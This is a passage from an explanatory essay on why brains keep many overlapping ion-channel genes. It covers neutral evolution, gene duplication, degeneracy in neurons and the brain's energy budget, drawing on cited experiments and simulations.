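Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the proposed examples are still speculative, and that the theory is verbal, without a full mathematical treatment. Nearly all the examples concern genes and protein complexes, and it is unclear how far the theory extends to tissues. It could in principle apply to a neuropeptide. If a peptide slightly calmed a circuit, mutations that made the circuit's cells too excitable would do little harm and could spread. Once they had spread, removing the peptide would cause seizures. This example of lock-in in a brain is hypothetical, and no actual case is known.

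Population size matters here too, because "neutral" in this theory means that drift outweighs selection, which happens when S is close to zero. Lock-in should therefore have been more common in animals, which have small effective populations, than in bacteria. Bacterial ribosomes are smaller than animal ribosomes, which fits this prediction, but bacteria also differ from animals in many other ways.

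### Copies that are dangerous to break

Some duplicate genes may have survived because mutations that break them can be harmful. Singh, Affeldt and colleagues (2012) proposed this for the early vertebrates in *On the Expansion of “Dangerous” Gene Repertoires by Whole-Genome Duplications*. An animal with a doubled genome can rarely have fertile young with its unduplicated relatives, so the doubling creates a new species in which every member has the extra copies, whether or not they are useful.

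Mutations then start to erode the spare copies. A mutation that only silences a spare copy does no harm. But in some genes, many mutations produce a damaging protein, such as a growth signal that never switches off. This harms the animal even though its other copies are fine, so selection removes the mutation and the copy stays intact for longer.

*On the expansion of “dangerous” gene families in vertebrates* (Affeldt, Singh and colleagues, 2014) found that 48% of 8,095 human genes linked to cancer and other genetic diseases have a surviving partner from the genome duplications, against 35% expected by chance. The paper also tested a rival explanation, that cells keep duplicates so that proteins that work together stay in the right proportions. If that were the reason, genes for permanent protein complexes should have kept most of their duplicates, but only 18 of 239 did. That explanation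 still has support, since *A comprehensive and accessible database of jawed-vertebrate ohnologs* describes long-kept duplicates as rich in genes whose dose matters.

The danger that a mutated gene will produce a harmful protein probably isn't enough to keep the gene forever. Deleting the whole copy would leave no harmful protein behind, and given enough time such a deletion would spread. But the danger could preserve the copy long enough for something else, such as a division of labour, to make it necessary. KCNQ2 is dangerous in this sense, because its defective subunits cause the severe form of its disease. So when a family of old duplicates contains many disease genes, the risk of disease may be part of the reason the family is still there.

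### Rebuilding ancient proteins

Two experiments tested whether complexity can grow without improvement. Both used ancestral reconstruction, in which researchers compare a protein's sequence across many living species, infer its most probable sequence in their common ancestor, and make that ancestral protein in the laboratory.

Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, studied a pump that makes compartments inside cells acidic. Neurons use the same pump when they fill vesicles with neurotransmitter. Part of the pump is a rotating ring of proteins embedded in a membrane. The ring contains two kinds of protein in animals but three in fungi, because one gene duplicated around 800 million years ago or earlier. Yeast now needs all three to grow in a high-calcium medium.

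The team used 139 sequences to rebuild the single protein that existed before the duplication, then put it into yeast cells that lacked one or both of its descendants, Vma3 and Vma11. It restored growth in cells lacking either one and partly restored it in cells lacking both. Together with the rebuilt ancestor of the third protein, Vma16, it also restored growth in cells that lacked all three modern proteins. So the old ring, made of two kinds of protein, could replace the new ring, made of three.

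The team then rebuilt the two proteins as they were after the duplication. Each could replace only its own modern descendant. To find out why, the researchers fixed each rebuilt protein's place in the ring by tethering it to one side or the other of Vma16. The ancestor from before the duplication worked on either side, but each of the two later proteins worked on only one, because it had lost a surface for binding one of its neighbours. The team also introduced single historical mutations into the ancestor. One, which changed a single amino acid, abolished its ability to work as Vma3, and another greatly reduced its ability to work as Vma11. Two small losses like these were enough to make an optional third protein essential.

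The experiment measured growth on one medium, which is a coarse test, and the single ancestor only partly rescued cells that lacked both descendants, possibly because it fits poorly with the modern Vma16. Finnigan and colleagues allow that specialisation could have brought some benefit. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight independent duplications that mimic this split. The repetition may mean that such damage happens easily, as the neutral account implies, or that the three-part ring has an advantage nobody has found.

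The Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020) describes the other experiment, in which Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues studied steroid hormone receptors, proteins that work in pairs. They rebuilt ancient versions and found that these worked the same alone as in pairs. Yet the pairing has lasted for 450 million years, for a chemical reason. Mutations often make a patch of a protein's surface oily. On a protein alone in water, an oily patch interferes with folding, so selection removes the mutation. Where two proteins touch, the patch is hidden from water and does no harm. Over time the contact surface becomes so oily that a protein on its own would clump or fall apart, so the pair can no longer separate.

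Hochberg and colleagues also searched a database of protein structures and found signs of this process in most of the families of paired or grouped proteins they examined. If they are right, many protein groupings in cells persist whether or not they do anything useful. Ion channels and receptors are also groupings of this kind, so the long association of an NMDA receptor's subunits is weak evidence of a benefit, though the subunits may still be useful.

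### How far the sodium channels fit

Humans have nine genes for the pore-forming part of voltage-gated sodium channels. Some work mainly in muscle, the heart or the nerves outside the brain, and four matter most in the brain. In the adult cortex, inhibitory neurons rely heavily on SCN1A, and excitatory neurons on SCN2A and SCN8A, while SCN3A is most active before birth. Fruit flies use only one such gene, *para*, and their cells make different versions of the channel by cutting and joining its RNA in different ways.

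If one ancestral gene served both inhibitory and excitatory neurons, and its duplicates then each lost part of that range, the result would look much like the modern division of labour. SCN1A would be essential to inhibitory neurons only because the other duplicates no longer did enough there. A child with one disabled copy of SCN1A would still develop Dravet syndrome, whether or not the duplication had once improved the brain.

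The fit is imperfect because the proteins have also diverged. SCN8A channels open at a slightly lower voltage than SCN2A channels. In many excitatory neurons, SCN8A channels cluster in the part of the axon where spikes begin, while SCN2A channels sit closer to the cell body and help the spike travel back into the cell body. The two genes have therefore done more than divide their ancestor's range, since a single neuron can use both channels in different places. This arrangement may give finer control of firing, although a single channel with intermediate properties might do nearly as well.

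The copies also have different histories. SCN1A, SCN2A and SCN3A lie next to one another on human chromosome 2, which suggests that local duplications produced them after the ancestors of land vertebrates split from those of most fish. SCN8A is on another chromosome and traces back to the earlier genome duplications. An explanation that holds for one pair of copies may therefore not hold for another.

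### The adaptationist reply

In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked biologists' habit of explaining every trait by its advantages. Their example was the tapering triangular spaces, which they called spandrels, between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. These spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive story failed, biologists made up another and seldom considered chance or side effects.

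Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that asking what a structure is for had driven progress in physiology for centuries. Since nobody can prove that chance produced a trait, he thought biologists should turn to chance only after adaptive explanations had failed. Doolittle, by contrast, grants in *A ratchet for protein complexity* (2012) that nobody can rule out a subtle advantage for the yeast ring, but writes that "neutrality would seem the most justifiable default hypothesis". Neither default settles a particular case, and the choice between them mainly affects what biologists believe about the thousands of parts that nobody has tested.

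The selection formula also applies to beneficial mutations, which gives the adaptationists a better argument than Mayr's. Yeasts and other fungi can have effective populations in the millions. With N at ten million, a mutation that raises fitness by one part in a million has S = 40 and reaches fixation about 40 times as often as a neutral one. A growth test in a dish would not detect such a benefit. Showing that a trait has no measurable advantage is therefore much weaker than showing that it has no advantage, especially in species with large populations. The gap is narrower for mammals, which have smaller populations, but it remains.

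Some duplicates clearly gained new functions. In the ancestor of Old World monkeys and apes, a gene for a light-sensitive pigment duplicated, and the copies came to respond best to different wavelengths, which gave these animals three-colour vision. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, is a mixed case. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues report that its subunits may have begun to pair without any benefit, but that when two pairs later joined, the subunits could immediately cooperate in binding oxygen.

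These cases include a sodium channel. Most bony fish have two copies of the muscle sodium channel gene and use both in muscle. Harold Zakon and colleagues reported in 2006 that in two groups of fish that evolved electric organs separately, one copy is no longer used in muscle and instead works in the electric organ, where it helps to shape the fish's signals. Its protein had changed quickly in regions that affect how the channel closes. This division of labour freed one copy for a new role in electrical signalling, which doesn't involve thinking.

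These cases show that the two accounts can be true of the same gene at different times, because damage can preserve a copy that selection later improves. *The altered evolutionary trajectories of gene duplicates* points out that whatever first preserves a copy need not be what later gives it new features. Damage can even create a function. In amphioxus, a small fish-like relative of the vertebrates, one steroid receptor lost its ability to respond to hormone and now blocks the genes that its partner would switch on. *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* presents this as a new role that arose through degeneration.

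### What would separate the accounts for a channel family

For SCN1A and its neighbours, four kinds of evidence would help:

- **Relatives that lack the duplication.** Fish split off before the local duplications that produced SCN1A, SCN2A and SCN3A. If the matching fish genes are active in both inhibitory and excitatory neurons, the ancestral gene probably was too, and the mammalian copies divided its range. If they are active in only one class, a mammalian copy gained new territory.
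- **Traces in the sequence.** *An Overview of Duplicated Gene Detection Methods* explains that models of adaptive specialisation predict advantageous mutations in the copies after a duplication, which leave a detectable pattern, while neutral division predicts none. Over hundreds of millions of years, later changes can blur that pattern.
- **Swapped genes.** Researchers could put the coding stretch of SCN2A under the control of SCN1A's switches in mice. If the inhibitory neurons then fired normally, the two proteins would be interchangeable and the copies would differ mainly in where they are active.
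- **A resurrected ancestor.** Researchers could rebuild the ancestral channel, as Finnigan and colleagues did with the yeast ring, and have mice use it in both classes of neuron in place of the modern copies.

The resurrected channel would be the most informative, because researchers could also test how well the mice learn. If the mice developed and learned normally, their brains would need several sodium channel genes only because the original copies had divided the ancestral gene's functions, though the extra genes might still have a benefit too small to measure. If the mice had seizures, either the modern channels help keep the brain stable or other parts of the animal have since adapted to them. If they were healthy but learned more slowly, that would be good evidence that the duplication had improved the mouse's mind.

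## The case that overlapping parts keep neurons stable

A neuron can last for an animal's whole life, but its membrane channels cannot. According to *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity*, cells constantly replace and modify these channels, yet a neuron's firing has to stay much the same. Neurons have several sodium and potassium channels with similar jobs. Whatever first produced this overlap, it may be useful now because it makes a neuron's firing easier to keep steady.

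### Different parts, same result

In 2001 Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that this kind of overlap occurs throughout biology. They called it degeneracy, meaning that different parts, or different combinations of parts, produce the same result. The genetic code is a simple case. *The pros and cons of degeneracy* (Goaillard and Dufour, 2014) gives the example of the amino acid serine. Every three-letter stretch of RNA that begins with UC codes for serine, so a mutation in the third letter leaves the protein unchanged.

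Redundancy means having a spare of the same thing. Yang and Prescott (2023), in *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*, compare a building with two power lines to one with a power line and a generator. A hurricane may bring down both lines, but it is less likely to take out a line and a generator together. Different parts fail for different reasons, so degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job, usually protects better than redundancy.

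Gene duplication initially produces two identical, redundant copies. If the copies change, as the sodium channel genes did, the redundancy can turn into degeneracy. Two of these channels, Nav1.7 and Nav1.8, work in the neurons that sense pain. Nav1.7 opens near the voltage at which a spike begins, and Nav1.8 opens only at higher voltages. Yang and Prescott report that when Nav1.7 is missing, the spike threshold rises into the range where Nav1.8 opens, so Nav1.8 can help start spikes.

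Such substitutions are harder because most channels are pleiotropic, meaning that each affects several properties at once. Suppose two dice show 2 and 3, and both their sum (5) and their product (6) must stay the same. Turning the dice to 4 and 1 keeps the sum but changes the product to 4. Similarly, a neuron that makes up for a lost channel with a different one may restore its firing rate but disrupt another property.

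### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

The best-known evidence for degeneracy in a neural circuit comes from crabs and lobsters. A small cluster of neurons drives their stomach muscles, and one circuit in it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit to find out how precisely its parts have to be set.

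Each simulated circuit had three cells and seven synapses. The researchers had five ready-made versions of two of the cells and six of the third. The versions of each cell differed in their levels of eight membrane currents. The researchers gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero up to a level that almost fixes the receiving cell's voltage. They simulated every combination, for a total of 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

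About 4 million of these (20%) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and of each burst, and passed a circuit only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average. In all, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total.

The successful circuits differed widely. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from zero to the maximum. In one pair of circuits with almost identical rhythms, all the settings that the researchers compared differed at least threefold. The seventh synapse, from the second group of neurons to the third, had to be weak. It exceeded 3 nanosiemens, near the bottom of the range, in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak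 in real animals.

These numbers also mean that nearly 98% of the combinations failed. A synapse could take almost any strength only if the rest of the circuit suited it, so the levels of the parts matter, but in relation to one another. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of simulations can settle how real circuits are built. Still, later simulations with a different kind of model neuron gave similar results. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), circuits with closely matching pyloric rhythms differed so widely that seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range.

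### How much real neurons vary

Measurements from living cells counter part of Nowotny's objection. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports that channel gene activity and the resulting currents vary two- to sixfold between neurons of the same type, across many cell types in the crustacean stomach and heart ganglia. *Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila* reports that the peak potassium current varies about fourfold in one identified motor neuron of the fruit fly.

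Some of this spread could be measurement error, but a comparison within animals suggests that much of it is real. Each crab has two neurons of a type called PD, which are electrically connected and fire together. The activity of one channel gene in these cells differs three- to fourfold between crabs, yet it is closely matched in the two PD neurons of the same crab. If the spread were only random error, the two neurons in one crab would differ about as much as neurons from different crabs.

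The levels of different channels are also related. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* (2009) describes crab stomach neurons in which the RNA for a channel varied up to fivefold, but the RNA levels of certain pairs of channels were correlated. The correlated pairs differed between cell types. One would expect such correlations if cells control the balance between channels more tightly than the amount of each.

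In *Ion‐channel degeneracy*, Mishra and Narayanan (2021) recorded from granule cells in slices of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They blocked four types of channel with drugs and took 21 measurements of each cell's electrical behaviour. Blocking either of two types raised the firing rate, and blocking a third lowered it. So several channels influence the same property, which degeneracy requires. The size of the effects differed from cell to cell, as expected if similar cells contain different mixtures of channels. Blocking the fourth type changed none of the measurements.

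Experiments with drugs that act within minutes can show overlap, but not whether a neuron can use the overlap to adjust itself. Slower experiments help answer that question. *Distinct Strategies Regulate Correlated Ion Channel mRNAs and Ionic Currents* (2024) reports that when researchers kept a crab neuron active for eight hours, one of its potassium currents grew and two others shrank. Neurons evidently change their mix of channels in response to their own activity, although this experiment doesn't show that the changes kept the neuron's output steady.

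### Counting channels and targets

Many mixtures of ion channels can give a neuron the same firing rate, but two or three channel types might provide enough freedom for that. Yang, Shakil and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal requirements for a neuron to coregulate many properties*, argue that neurons need more types because they have to hold many properties steady at once.

The researchers began with a neuron from a mouse hippocampus. A drug blocked one of its potassium currents, the M current, and the neuron fired faster. They then used a technique called dynamic clamp, in which a computer reads the cell's voltage many times a second and injects the current that a chosen channel would have carried. An artificial M current restored both the firing rate and the pattern of spikes. A different artificial potassium current, one that builds up with each spike, restored the rate but not the pattern,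 because the spikes became more evenly spaced and often came at different times. The demonstration used a single neuron, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

More channels give the cell more ways to correct the side effects. Let N, K and L be changes in a neuron's sodium, potassium and leak channels (leak channels stay open at all voltages). Near a working setting, each target that the cell must hold gives one equation. With made-up coefficients, keeping the firing rate and the energy use constant might require:

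N − K − L = 0 (firing rate)

N + K − 3L = 0 (energy use)

If leak rises by one unit, the cell can restore both properties by adding two units of sodium and one of potassium, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. If leak rises by two units, the cell can add four units of sodium and two of potassium. The solutions therefore lie along a line, which has one dimension because there are three channels and two targets.

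Now add a target. A neuron's input resistance, which is how far its voltage moves when a given current enters, depends on how many channels are open in total:

N + K + L = 0 (input resistance)

The earlier repair no longer works, because 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Only N = K = L = 0 satisfies all three equations, so the line has shrunk to a point, which has 3 − 3 = 0 dimensions. The cell can still hold all three targets, but with only one mixture of channels.

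Finally, if the cell can't control leak and leak rises by one unit, raising sodium by two units and potassium by one still keeps the firing rate and energy use on target. But keeping input resistance on target requires N + K = −1, and here N + K = 3, so no mixture of the two channels meets all three targets.

In general, with n adjustable channels and m targets, the solutions form a space of about n − m dimensions. Yang and colleagues found the same sequence in a simulated neuron. Its equations are not linear, so the solutions for each target form a curved surface. The surface for a firing rate of 40 spikes per second intersected the surface for an energy efficiency of 23.5% along a curve, and adding a target for input resistance reduced the curve to a point. When the researchers then fixed leak at 2 units, no setting met all three targets, although one would have at 1.95. Real cells tolerate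 some error, so a miss that small might not matter, but a larger disturbance would.

Having enough channels doesn't guarantee that a neuron can meet both targets. In another simulation with three channels, the researchers asked for the same firing rate and an energy efficiency of at least 30%. No mixture of channels met both targets, and the neuron settled on a compromise that met neither. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a simulated neuron that had one mechanism to hold its calcium steady and another to change its firing on demand. The two mechanisms worked together only when some mixture of channels suited both.

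Yang and colleagues think this may explain why evolution produced such diverse channels. Every cell has to control its volume, acidity and energy supply, and neurons also have to control their spikes using many of the same ion flows. Extra channel types would have let cells add the new function without losing control of the old ones. The correlations between channels in crab neurons give this some support. In the simulations, pairs of channels became strongly correlated only when n − m was small, so the researchers infer that real neurons may regulate nearly as many properties as their channels allow.

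However, *Higher-order interactions in neuronal function* (2025) suggests another explanation for the correlations. Neurons may use only a small part of the mixtures that would work, perhaps because adjusting genes under shared control together is easier and takes fewer resources. A more basic problem is that nobody has a full list of the properties that any neuron regulates. Without the number of these properties, m, the counting argument can explain why a neuron benefits from more channel types than targets, but it can't predict whether a neuron should have ten types or forty.

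### Model neurons with fewer channels

Extra channels can help even in a neuron with no regulation. Schneider, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Biological complexity facilitates tuning of the neuronal parameter space*, removed channels from a detailed model of a mouse granule cell and retuned those that remained. They reduced the model from 15 channel types to five while keeping its behaviour normal, meaning that nine features of its spikes stayed within two standard deviations of recordings from real cells.

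The team then made 20,000 versions of each model by randomly setting most of its channel levels between zero and twice their tuned values, and counted how many still behaved normally.

| Channel types in the model | Channel settings in the model | Random versions that behaved normally |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27 | about 5.7% |
| 9 | 13 | about 3.3% |
| 5 | 9 | about 0.7% |

The gap was also large for smaller disturbances. When the levels stayed within 20% of the tuned values, over 80% of the full models worked, compared with about 30% of the five-channel models. To mimic the steady replacement of proteins, the researchers repeatedly changed every level by up to 5% until the model failed. The full model lasted longest on average. They also removed either an important potassium channel or an important calcium channel and retuned the rest. The full model recovered from each loss, but the smaller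 models did not.

Schneider and colleagues explain most of this with the law of large numbers. If several similar channels contribute to one current, a random excess in one tends to cancel a shortage in another. Their toy model draws random numbers between 0 and 2 and counts as working if the average is within 0.015 of 1. The chance of working is 1.5% with one number, about 4.5% with five, and about 5.8% with eight. The benefit shrinks if the numbers tend to be high or low together, as they would if one fault affected many channel genes.

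The number of channels mattered more than their kinds. The team extended the five-channel model with up to 20 artificial channels, which were copies of its potassium and calcium channels that opened and closed at different speeds. The share of working versions rose until it levelled off at 15 to 20 extra channels, and a model of a different hippocampal cell gave a similar result. Averaging therefore requires only more channels of a similar kind, whereas the counting argument requires channels with different effects, though a real neuron could benefit from both.

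The study supports the conclusion that a variety of channel types makes a workable neuron easier to find and harder to disrupt. But five types were enough to produce normal spikes, so this cell did not need the other ten for its basic firing behaviour. The models also lacked the feedback that real cells use to correct their channel levels, which might let a cell with five types do better than the simulations suggest.

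### Why selection would keep a replaceable channel

On this account, a neuron could manage without almost any one of its channels but is better off with many. This complicates the inference that neurons need the channels evolution has kept. If two channels overlapped completely, drift would eventually remove one, so for selection to keep both, each must add either an effect that the other lacks or a small gain in reliability. The gain in reliability that Schneider and colleagues found could plausibly be large enough, since selection in a large population can preserve very small benefits, but no one has measured how much it helps an animal survive and reproduce.

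The variety of channels, then, mainly helps regulate a living cell. Mice and people still need it indirectly for cognition, because neurons that drift out of their working range can cause seizures or fall silent. But a channel that helps keep neurons in that range is not necessarily part of how a brain learns or reasons.

### Where degeneracy fails

Some channels, such as SCN1A, have no good substitute, as Dravet syndrome shows. Migliore, Lupascu and colleagues (2018) simulated hippocampal neurons in *The physiological variability of channel density in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells* and found that some channels had to stay close to a fixed level while others could vary widely. The channels that needed fixed levels differed between cell types. So degeneracy applies to only some of a neuron's channels, and the claim that no single channel is essential is too strong.

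Degeneracy can preserve a property without preserving its exact value. Some hippocampal neurons respond most strongly to inputs at a particular frequency, a property called resonance. Rathour and Narayanan (2019), in *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, explain that either of two kinds of channel can produce resonance, so it disappears only if both are gone. Losing one kind may change the resonance's strength or frequency. Rathour and Narayanan also warn against treating degeneracy as a guarantee of repair, because a cell that could compensate for a lost part in several ways may not do so.

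Stress reveals differences that don't show under ordinary conditions. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020) reports that the crab's pyloric rhythm runs two to three times as fast across a 15°C range but keeps its order and relative timing. To build a model that does the same, the researchers had to choose 31 channel and synapse strengths and 24 factors for how quickly each process speeds up with warmth. They describe finding a working set at random as virtually impossible and had to use an optimisation method. Many mixtures produce the rhythm at one temperature, but far fewer produce it at all of them.

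Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, found a similar problem with potassium, which builds up outside neurons during intense activity and seizures. They simulated 500 mixtures of sodium, potassium and chloride conductances at 20 levels of outside potassium. In one example, two mixtures responded almost alike to a pulse of current at a normal potassium level. At a high level, both fired bursts without input, but in different patterns. Other mixtures went through the same sequence of changes at different potassium levels, so some neurons would reach a seizure-like state sooner than others that had looked the same.

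*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that an updated model of the pyloric circuit was less disrupted by changes in its synapses than by changes in its cells' own ion channels.

These failures weaken the claim that a neuron's channels are interchangeable, but they strengthen the case for having many types. A neuron that must work when hot and cold, or when potassium is high and low, has more targets, so by the counting argument it needs more adjustable channels to meet them. A channel that seems useless under mild laboratory conditions may matter to a crab on a warm shore. The heat argument is weaker for mammals, which keep their brains within a few degrees of 37°C.

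Degeneracy can also harm an animal by stabilising the wrong state. Mice bred without Nav1.7 and Nav1.8 in their pain-sensing neurons still develop chronic pain after nerve injury. Goaillard and Dufour suggest that the cells may compensate for the missing sodium current by reducing their potassium current, which would keep them just as excitable. This may be one reason drugs aimed at a single channel often disappoint.

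### Whether an artificial unit has the same problem

An artificial unit in a trained network multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. A chip stores each weight as bits and can reload it exactly, so the weight does not wear out or need to be rebuilt from proteins every few days. The unit also has no volume, acidity or energy supply to control. It therefore has very few targets to meet, and the argument that a neuron needs many channel types to meet many targets hardly applies to it.

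Artificial neural networks do have a stability problem during training, when the weights keep changing and signals can grow or shrink as they pass through the layers. Engineers usually handle this with normalisation, which rescales the signals to a standard range. The same formula works for every unit, and the units do not have to be of different kinds.

Analog chips are closer to the biological case because they store weights as physical properties of their components, which can drift with time and temperature. Variety might help keep them stable, and *Degeneracy* (2010) proposes it as a design principle for making engineered systems more robust. But engineers can also recalibrate a drifting chip from a digital copy of its weights, which a neuron does not have.

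The remaining doubt is that some channels may do more than keep the cell steady. In the mouse neuron that Yang and colleagues recorded, two potassium currents gave the same firing rate but different spike times. If other neurons use those times as information, the choice of channel affects what the brain computes. A machine would then need to make the same distinction, though it could do so with different weights or a different function instead of a second kind of channel.

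## What the brain's energy budget explains

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. People draw opposite conclusions from this. The pruning argument is that evolution would have removed anything useless from an organ that uses so much energy, so the parts that remain must matter. Treviño, Arias-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroscience of Behavior*, reason this way about the brain's constant internal activity, writing that evolution "would be unlikely to tolerate such expense unless it conferred clear adaptive value". The economy argument is that many of the brain's features exist to save energy, so a machine with ample power can omit them. Akarca, in *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, shares the economy argument's premise that evolution often finds energy-efficient solutions, but thinks AI developers should learn from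 the brain's constraints.

Both arguments depend on what the brain spends its energy on.

### Where the energy goes

Cells power most of their work with ATP, a small molecule that they make from food and oxygen. Neurons use more ATP for pumping ions across their membranes than for anything else. Each signal lets sodium into the cell, and a pump in the membrane uses one ATP for every three sodium ions it pushes back out. Researchers can therefore estimate how much energy a signal uses by counting the ions that cross the membrane.

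Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated the energy used for signalling in rodents and attributed almost half of it to spikes. They relied on a measurement from the squid giant axon, where a spike lets in about four times as much sodium as it needs. Later recordings from mammalian neurons gave much lower ratios, and Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) revised the budget in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*.

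| Share of signalling energy | Cerebral cortex, 2001 | Cerebral cortex, 2012 | Cerebellar cortex, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currents through receptors at synapses | 34% | 50% | 22% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Holding the resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 54% |
| Releasing transmitter | about 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Recycling transmitter | 3% | 4% | 3% |

These shares leave out housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules, which takes between a quarter and a half of the total energy. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one housekeeping process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured the drop in the tissue's oxygen use. Rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton and making lipids used a lot of energy, but making proteins used little. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, suggests that earlier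 estimates of the energy needed to recycle the vesicles that hold transmitter were too low, so the budget may change again.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted the 2001 budget to people. One spike in an average human cortical neuron uses about 2.4 billion ATP, roughly half of it at the synapses where the spike arrives. After subtracting the cortex's other energy uses from the total implied by its measured glucose use, Lennie found enough energy left for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or one every six seconds. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, only about one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. Replacing the squid figure with the one for mammalian cortex raises the average to only about 0.2 spikes per second.

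### Charge is expensive and variety is cheap

No entry in the budget depends on how many different genes a neuron uses. Suppose one neuron has a thousand potassium channels from a single gene, and another has a thousand from ten genes. If the same charge crosses both membranes, both neurons use the same amount of energy to pump the ions back.

A neuron's size matters far more. A Purkinje cell, one of the largest neurons in the cerebellum, uses about 60 times as much energy as a granule cell, one of the smallest, because its larger membrane lets through more ions. Granule cells are so numerous, though, that together they use two-thirds of the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011) compared whole brains in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates.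 A brain's total energy use therefore rises roughly in line with its number of neurons.

Building a channel also takes little energy compared with running it. A sodium channel protein has about 2,000 amino acids. According to *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter on cell evolution, a cell uses about 30 ATP to supply an average amino acid and about four more to join it to the chain, so the whole protein takes about 68,000 ATP. An open sodium channel passes roughly 6 million ions per second, and pumping those out takes 2 million ATP. After about 34 milliseconds of open time, running the channel has used more energy than building it. If the channel opens for half a millisecond in each spike and the neuron fires four spikes per second, it reaches that point in less than 20 seconds, whereas the protein lasts for days.

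### What one more gene costs

In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov (2015) calculated how much energy cells use to copy a gene's DNA, transcribe it into RNA and make its protein. Each process takes a smaller share of a cell's energy budget as cells get larger. In bacteria, these shares are usually large enough for selection to act on. In organisms with small effective populations, they are often too small, so a gene can spread even if it wastes a little energy.

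According to Schavemaker and Lynch's 2025 review, *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, duplicating any gene in yeast uses enough energy for selection to oppose it. In the roundworm *C. elegans* and the plant thale cress, many genes can be duplicated without selection opposing it.

The cost for a large animal can be estimated in four steps, using the chapter's figures and the selection formula given earlier:

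1. Copying DNA and making the proteins that package it costs about 580 ATP per base pair in a cell with two sets of chromosomes. A gene of 100,000 base pairs, non-coding stretches included, costs 58 million ATP.
2. A fairly large animal cell, with a volume of 2,500 cubic micrometres, spends about 53 trillion ATP on building itself. The gene's share is about one part in a million.
3. Assume that fitness falls by the same proportion as the extra energy. (For dividing cells, the theory gives a loss about 30% smaller.) Each of the animal's two copies then lowers fitness by about one part in two million.
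4. With an effective population of 10,000, S = −4 × 10,000 × 0.0000005 = −0.02. The useless gene spreads through the species about 99% as often as one that costs nothing.

This covers only the DNA, which is the right comparison if a cell divides a fixed number of channels between two genes instead of making more. If the new gene instead added a million sodium channel proteins to every neuron, and the cell replaced them every five days, that would use about 1/95,000 of the body's energy. Letting in 1% more sodium with each spike would use about 1/3,100, if the whole brain spends its energy as the cortex does.

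| Wasteful change | Share of energy used | Rate of spread at N = 10,000, relative to a costless change | Rate of spread at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more gene, no extra protein | 1 part in a million | 99% | 90% |
| One more gene and a million extra channel proteins per neuron | 1 part in 95,000 | 90% | 29% |
| 1% more sodium entering with each spike | 1 part in 3,100 | 1% | practically never |

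These figures are rough, and the second and third rows include only the energy. Extra proteins can do other harm. When researchers made bacteria produce enzymes for digesting a sugar that wasn't there, the bacteria slowed down more than the energy theory predicts, perhaps because the proteins got in the way of other processes.

Biologists also disagree about how much energy an amino acid requires. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* puts Lynch and Marinov's figure for the bacterium *E. coli* at 84 or more times the true value, and *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* continues the dispute. If the critics are right, an extra protein takes even less energy, and animals are even less likely to lose a gene because of the energy it uses.

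The pruning argument therefore fails for individual genes. Mutations would break a useless channel gene just as fast in an organ that used little energy, so the brain's high energy use adds almost nothing to the evidence from the gene's age.

The argument works better for large groups of neurons. In species with two sets of chromosomes, selection can act on a change when its effect on fitness exceeds about 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. This threshold is one part in 20,000 for N = 10,000. That fraction of the body's energy is one part in 4,000 of the brain's, enough to run about 21 million of its 86 billion neurons if all neurons use the same amount. Selection could act against a useless group of 100 million neurons, provided that some mutation could remove the group without doing other damage. The energy used by a useless group of 50,000 would be too small for selection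 to act on. A large group that is useful enough to justify its energy use may control breathing or posture rather than contribute to intelligence. Energy use also does not explain why two groups are of different types, because turning them into one type would save nothing if the number of neurons and their activity stayed the same.

### Features that save energy

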